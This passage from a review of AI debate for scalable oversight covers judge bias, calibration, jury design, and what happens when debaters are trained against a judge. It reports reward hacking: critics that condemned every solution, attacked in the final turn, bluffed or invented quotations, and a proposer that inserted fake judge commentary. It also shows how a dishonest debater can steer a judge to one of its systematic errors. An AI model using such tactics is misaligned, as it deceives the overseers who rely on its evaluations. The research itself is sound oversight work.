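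The team then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to debate against copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't see. On each of one debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. The reward for each speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side, regardless of which answer was correct. Training made the model more likely to produce the speech with the higher reward.

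The judge's accuracy nevertheless rose by 4 points after this training (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants in the same way produced no such gain. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training, depended on how it received the arguments.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
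| Debate | 77% |

The rise from 68% to 72% shows the judge's agreeableness cancelling out. If the judge overrates every consultant by the same amount, both answers benefit equally, and averaging removes the bias, just as swapping the answers removes a constant preference for one position. The debaters' replies to each other added at most 2 points. One-round debates, which contain no replies, were as accurate as two-round ones.

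Debaters might learn to exploit a trained judge's weaknesses. To check for this, the team used an untrained GPT-4o to judge the same contests. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The trained debaters also quoted about twice as much of the story as before training, while the trained consultants quoted less. This suggests that the debaters had become better in ways that both judges can detect. But both judges are OpenAI models, and a weakness they share would also produce a high correlation.

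### Correcting confidence

Khan and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy for GPT-4-Turbo and human judges on the same transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident, while the humans who judged debates were underconfident.

A judge with good confidence ratings can abstain when unsure. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to 94% on the 65% of debates that remained. The discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, so these judges were cautious in rating their confidence. Discarding GPT-4-Turbo's least confident verdicts helped less, particularly in consultancies, where even its most confident verdicts weren't very accurate.

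Recalibration can correct an overconfident judge. It requires the judge's verdicts on debates that have known answers and were not used in training.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 65% | 300 | 180 | 60% |

From then on, the developer reads "95%" as 80% and adjusts the other confidence levels in the same way. With a threshold of 75%, the developer would have accepted the first two groups before the correction, a total of 700 verdicts with 76% accuracy. After the correction, the developer accepts only the first group, 400 verdicts with 80% accuracy, and passes the other 600 to a person or a further round of debate.

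A developer with fewer held-out verdicts can multiply the log-odds of every rating by one constant. Halving the log-odds here would turn ratings of 95%, 80% and 65% into 81%, 67% and 58%, close to the observed rates. Both methods help a developer know which verdicts to trust, but neither changes which answer the judge picks, so accuracy over all 1,000 debates stays at 71%.

When verified answers are scarce, human comparisons can be used to correct model judges instead. *DIAL* estimates each judge's order effect separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the judges with human preferences, which may also be biased.

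Calibration holds only for debates like those used to measure it. Suppose debaters later start inventing experts, and the wrong side does so in 100 of the next 400 debates that the judge decides at "95%". If the judge is right in 40 of those 100 and in 240 of the other 300, its accuracy across all 400 is 70%, but the table still gives 80%. A confidence threshold wouldn't catch the failures, because the judge is just as confident when an invented expert has fooled it.

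Something similar happened to a judge that Arnesen and colleagues had trained to side with consultants about half the time, which is how often they were right. The judge sided with Llama 3 8B only 36% of the time. The researchers suspect that Llama's style was unfamiliar, because the training transcripts came from people and GPT-4 models, although Llama may simply have argued worse. If an unfamiliar style can make a judge too sceptical, one that it favours could make it too trusting. Developers would therefore need to keep testing the judge on new debates between the current debaters, using questions with known answers.

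### Choosing human judges

Developers can choose which people to employ as judges, though they can't retrain them as they retrain models. Khan and colleagues reduced 30 recruits to 21 after a test phase. They kept judges who tended to agree with others and explained their verdicts well, and deliberately didn't use the correct answers to select them. Debate is meant for questions to which nobody knows the answer, so selecting judges by their correct answers would make the experiment unrealistic.

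Selecting judges for agreement can also select for shared bias. If most recruits favour the longer argument, one who doesn't will often disagree with them and may be dropped. Judges' explanations give some protection, since a reader can see whether the verdict rests on evidence. They help less with influences that judges don't notice, such as the order of the answers.

### More verdicts on each debate

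A majority vote over several verdicts on the same debate can cancel some errors. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for three verdicts per debate, using a setting that makes its output more varied. The majority verdict was about 4 percentage points more accurate than a single verdict, a 19% reduction in errors. Using more than three votes did not improve accuracy further. In consultancies, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. With human judges, pooling several verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

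The benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Now suppose all the judges are wrong on the same 20% of debates, for instance because the wrong side always pads its argument in those debates. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, so each must be right in 87.5% of the other debates. A panel of any size can be right in at most 80% of debates, because every judge votes for the wrong side in the remaining 20%.

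| Judges | Fully independent | Shared error on 20% of debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |

The shared error causes a loss of less than 2 points with three judges, which a small trial could easily miss, but more than 10 points with nine.

Shared errors are common among language models. Researchers summarise them by the average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges, and convert this to the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

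effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and instructions had a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Under this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this to at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than rewording the instructions.

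That panel still beat each of its members, but other panels have shown little or no advantage over the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), which had small models decide whether answers were correct, the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% with a third of the computation.

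How well a panel reduces a bias depends on whether its members share it. Self-preference should weaken when the judges come from different families, because each favours its own text. Position bias can partly cancel if some judges favour the first slot and others the second. A panel would reduce length bias much less, since ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer answer more often than people did.

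### Judges that discuss their verdicts

A panel can also exchange arguments before deciding. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model judge a pair of answers and a second model criticise the judgement. The first model could then revise its verdict. They ran three rounds and measured how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked for independent reasoning first.

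The table gives the share of verdicts on chat answers that survived the swap, when the judge and its critic were the same model.

| Model | Alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |

Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing and every type of bias, and later rounds didn't restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias. Discussion may instead have added noise, because the instructions encouraged the critic to disagree, which might make a judge change its verdict more often even when the answers hadn't changed. Repeating the discussion on unaltered pairs of answers would distinguish the two explanations. In either case, discussion made the verdicts less dependable,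 and in *SLMJury* no discussion between judges outperformed the strongest judge in it.

In a second arrangement, several models judged independently, and another model either selected one of their judgements or wrote its own after reading them all. This avoided most of the damage, and overall consistency stayed within about 2% of a single judge's. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini kept 85.4% of its verdicts after a swap when it read judgements from four models, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone.

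Discussion also did less harm when the critic had no position bias. Ma and colleagues used a model that had been altered internally so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under swapping was 83.1% after three rounds, compared with 79.3% alone. However, the critic was also a different model from the others, and the main results include no discussions with its unaltered version, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of model.

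## What happens when debaters are trained to please a biased judge?

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts rewards whatever persuades that judge. Before training, a debater may bluff or pad an argument only occasionally, so the judge's weakness for these tactics affects few verdicts. Training makes tactics that win more common, so the same weakness can then decide many debates, even though the judge hasn't changed.

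How much this helps the wrong answer depends on which side can use the weakness. In a simple model,

log-odds that the correct answer wins = *t* + *r*.

The truth advantage, *t*, is how much easier the correct answer is to defend. The rhetoric advantage, *r*, is the honest side's lead in everything else that moves the judge. The numbers below are invented, with *t* fixed at 0.8.

| What the debaters have learned | *r* | Correct answer wins |
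|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 69% |
| Both sides gain 1.0 from padding | 0 | 69% |
| Only the false side gains 0.5 | −0.5 | 57% |
| Only the false side gains 1.0 | −1.0 | 45% |

If both debaters learn to pad their arguments, the effects on the judge cancel out. A tactic can still bias the result if it helps the debater defending the false answer more, or if an honest debater won't use it. Inventing evidence and hiding doubts are examples of such tactics.

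Training may also increase the truth advantage *t*, because a more skilled debater finds better evidence and rebuttals. The outcome depends on whether *t* grows faster than the false side's lead. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. A judge who does well with untrained debaters could still do badly on that measure.

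### Selecting persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by selecting arguments instead of training the debaters. They used best-of-N selection, which keeps the most persuasive of N drafts (16 in their main experiment). The model that chose the drafts couldn't see the story, so the selection simulated optimising against the judge.

They built 20 debaters from four language models, with different amounts of selection and revision, and ran a tournament. Each debater received one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and the gap was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. This gap corresponds to *t* in the model above, where a *t* of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on questions not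 used in the tournament, judges reached more accurate verdicts with the more persuasive debaters.

Selection had the opposite effect in consultancy. Since the consultant defends the right answer half of the time, the judge's accuracy is

½ [P(accepts | consultant is right) + 1 − P(accepts | consultant is wrong)].

Suppose half of the consultants are right, and a judge accepts 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge is then 62.5% accurate. If selection raises these acceptance rates to 92% and 80%, accuracy falls to 56%, compared with 50% for a judge who accepts everything. Khan and colleagues found that selection did help the wrong consultants more than the right ones. Right consultants have less to gain because the judge already accepts most of them, and wrong consultants face no opponent who could expose their errors.

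The debate result is encouraging, but the debates used verified quotations and word limits, which had already ruled out two easy ways to win without evidence. The choice of language model also predicted persuasiveness better than anything else, so some of the most persuasive debaters may have been better at reading the story. That would raise the judge's accuracy without showing that pressure to win is harmless.

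Best-of-N is also a fairly weak form of pressure. Suppose the rhetorical pull of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. The best of 16 drafts will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 0.53. The best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above it, so generating more than sixty times as many drafts less than doubles the gain. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes what the model writes. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, note that it can gradually reach behaviour that the original model would almost never produce.

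### Is the opponent's training necessary?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* applied selection to both sides separately. One model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another, the critic, attacked the solution. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, the team generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model scored every combination. The team could then calculate the outcome of any amount of selection from this one pool. If a solution has rank *k* out of *N* (with the best ranked *N*), the probability that best-of-*n* picks it is

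(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The critic's critiques are ranked in the opposite order, so selection favours those that hurt the proposer most. The proposer's solutions are then ranked by how well they survive those critiques.

Without a critic, selection made solutions to the programming problems more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic largely removed this problem, even when the critic had learned nothing about the judge. Selecting the critic's best attacks made no detectable difference compared with using an ordinary critique.

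The team suggests this may be because the proposer was not under enough pressure to outwit an ordinary critic. Their estimates also became noisier as selection increased, so the team could have missed a small benefit. Training experiments, which put more pressure on the proposer, suggest a different answer.

### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters through self-play in 2024, they assigned each debater an answer. In two training experiments from 2026, the proposer chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, and the critic earned reward for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong.

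Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They compared four training runs, two using different forms of debate, one using a proposer without a critic, and one using a proposer rewarded for matching the known answers. Accuracy on new problems rose in all four. As the team had hoped, both debate runs finished between the other two. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart.

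In the longer debate, where the critic spoke twice, the weak judge's agreement with the known answers fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to approve of the solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

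The model from the start of the section helps explain why solutions improved while verdicts deteriorated. Here *r* is now the critic's lead over the proposer, which works against correct and incorrect solutions alike. A correct solution wins with log-odds of 0.8 − *r*, and an incorrect one with −0.8 − *r*.

| Critic's lead | Correct solution wins | Incorrect solution wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
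| 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 1 | 45% | 14% | 31 points |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 3 points |

Wells and colleagues had the proposer attempt each problem several times and compared each reward with the average for that problem. A penalty that falls on every attempt therefore cancels out, and the proposer learns from the difference in the last column. Most of that difference remains with a lead of 1, but very little remains with a lead of 4, so the exploitation could eventually stop progress.

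The same model may explain why the judge's accuracy can fall as the proposer improves. With a critic's lead of 1, the judge is right about 65% of the time if half of the solutions are correct. If 90% are correct, the judge is right only 49% of the time, because the bias then works against a correct solution in nine out of ten debates.

Wells and colleagues call their results "signs-of-life". The main comparison comes from one random seed, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the run without a critic. They also did not do a run with an untrained critic, which would have shown whether training the critic helped.

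### Debate with a limit on the critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with more capable models. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in an American mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and received no training. It voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

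They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct solutions accepted and incorrect ones rejected, and FP and FN the numbers of incorrect solutions accepted and correct ones rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.47. If the proposer then persuades the judge to accept 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the incorrect ones, accuracy falls only to 77%, but MCC falls by about half, to 0.24.

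| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the third. The gain in peak accuracy is only two percentage points. The stability afterwards probably matters more, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

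In the run without a critic, the proposer came to depend on the judge's weakness, adding commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary, and by the 60% mark nearly all did. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

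Another experiment suggests why such weaknesses spread so readily. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, a model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The reward of a model trained on the judge's votes carried over better to new problems. They think this is because mathematical skills are specific to certain problems, while a trick that works on the judge may work on every problem.

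### Why did one critic exploit the judge more than the other?

In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, critics also exploited the judge's bias toward longer critiques. Without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques until they won on almost every problem. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward of any critic that went over. The researchers expect debate training to teach players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

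This suggests that the word limit explains much of the difference between the two studies. Wells and colleagues cut off each turn at 768 tokens, which leaves room for several hundred words. They attribute much of the exploitation to the critic speaking last, but the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge was not similarly exploited. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so they think Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

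The word limits left little room to explain a subtle error, and they didn't make the critic honest. In most runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, and a critic with openly adversarial instructions behaved the same way. So if the reward favours a tactic, a developer can't count on instructions alone to keep an honest debater from using it.

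Convincing the judge of the truth was also hard to learn. In a separate experiment, the team used known answers to train a critic against fixed solutions. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but when the team rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because its verdict was hard to change. In terms of the model, a debater's ability to recognize the correct answer does little to raise *t* if the debater can't convince the judge.

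Letting the proposer reply to the critique helped with a weakened judge but not with the normal one. The team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. This judge deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the proposer could reply. It was easily swayed by critics that bluffed or made up quotations. Once the proposer could answer them, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics, but both sides also became more aggressive.

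Some of the stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to solve problems. A run without a critic at the same low rate would show how much this matters. Slower learning can't easily explain the higher peak, though the analysis somewhat understates the uncertainty in that peak by treating several attempts at one problem as independent.

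Kenton and colleagues also disagree with Arcadia Alignment about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic. Both findings could be right. An ordinary critique may be enough against the best of ten solutions, while a proposer in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed critic misses.

### When one mistake is enough

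All of these experiments used models as judges. Wen and colleagues gave an early warning about human evaluators in 2024. According to Kenton and colleagues, that work showed that RLHF can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. Its setup is closer to consultancy than to debate.

An opponent doesn't solve the problem if the judge makes systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes these errors as a weak point for debate. It treats a debate as a tree of smaller questions, and people answer the ones at the ends of the branches. The debaters influence which branch the judge sees, so a dishonest debater can look for one that ends in a question people get wrong.

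In the debate about counting primes, one false belief held by the judge is enough for a dishonest debater to win, whether by making a claim or by challenging one. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about the other 98 positive integers below 100. Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, one too many, and counts 91 among them. Bob correctly keeps pointing to the half that contains the error until only 91 is left, and the judge then rules for Alice. If Alice had given the true total of 25, Bob could have led the dispute to 91 and beaten her.

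According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that what matters is the judge's reliability on the worst claims a debater can reach, not its average reliability. They propose juries of diverse judges as a possible remedy.

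A jury helps because the liar must mislead most of its members with the same claim. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 1% of a million numbers. A liar facing one judge has 10,000 false endings to choose from. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority is wrong about only about 300 numbers. If the judges share all their errors, the jury is no better than one judge. Even 300 is more than the liar needs, so the benefit depends on how hard those numbers are to find.

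Carro and colleagues tested human and model juries on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The best procedure for human juries was a vote weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No procedure significantly improved the accuracy of model juries, and going from three judges to seven did not reliably help.

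Discussion among model judges worked better in diverse panels. In panels of a single model, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong one corrected itself. Diverse panels reversed this pattern. However, their members differed both in the underlying model and in the demographic character they were told to adopt, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. The debaters also argued for assigned statements and weren't trained against the juries, so they weren't searching for claims that most jurors would get wrong.
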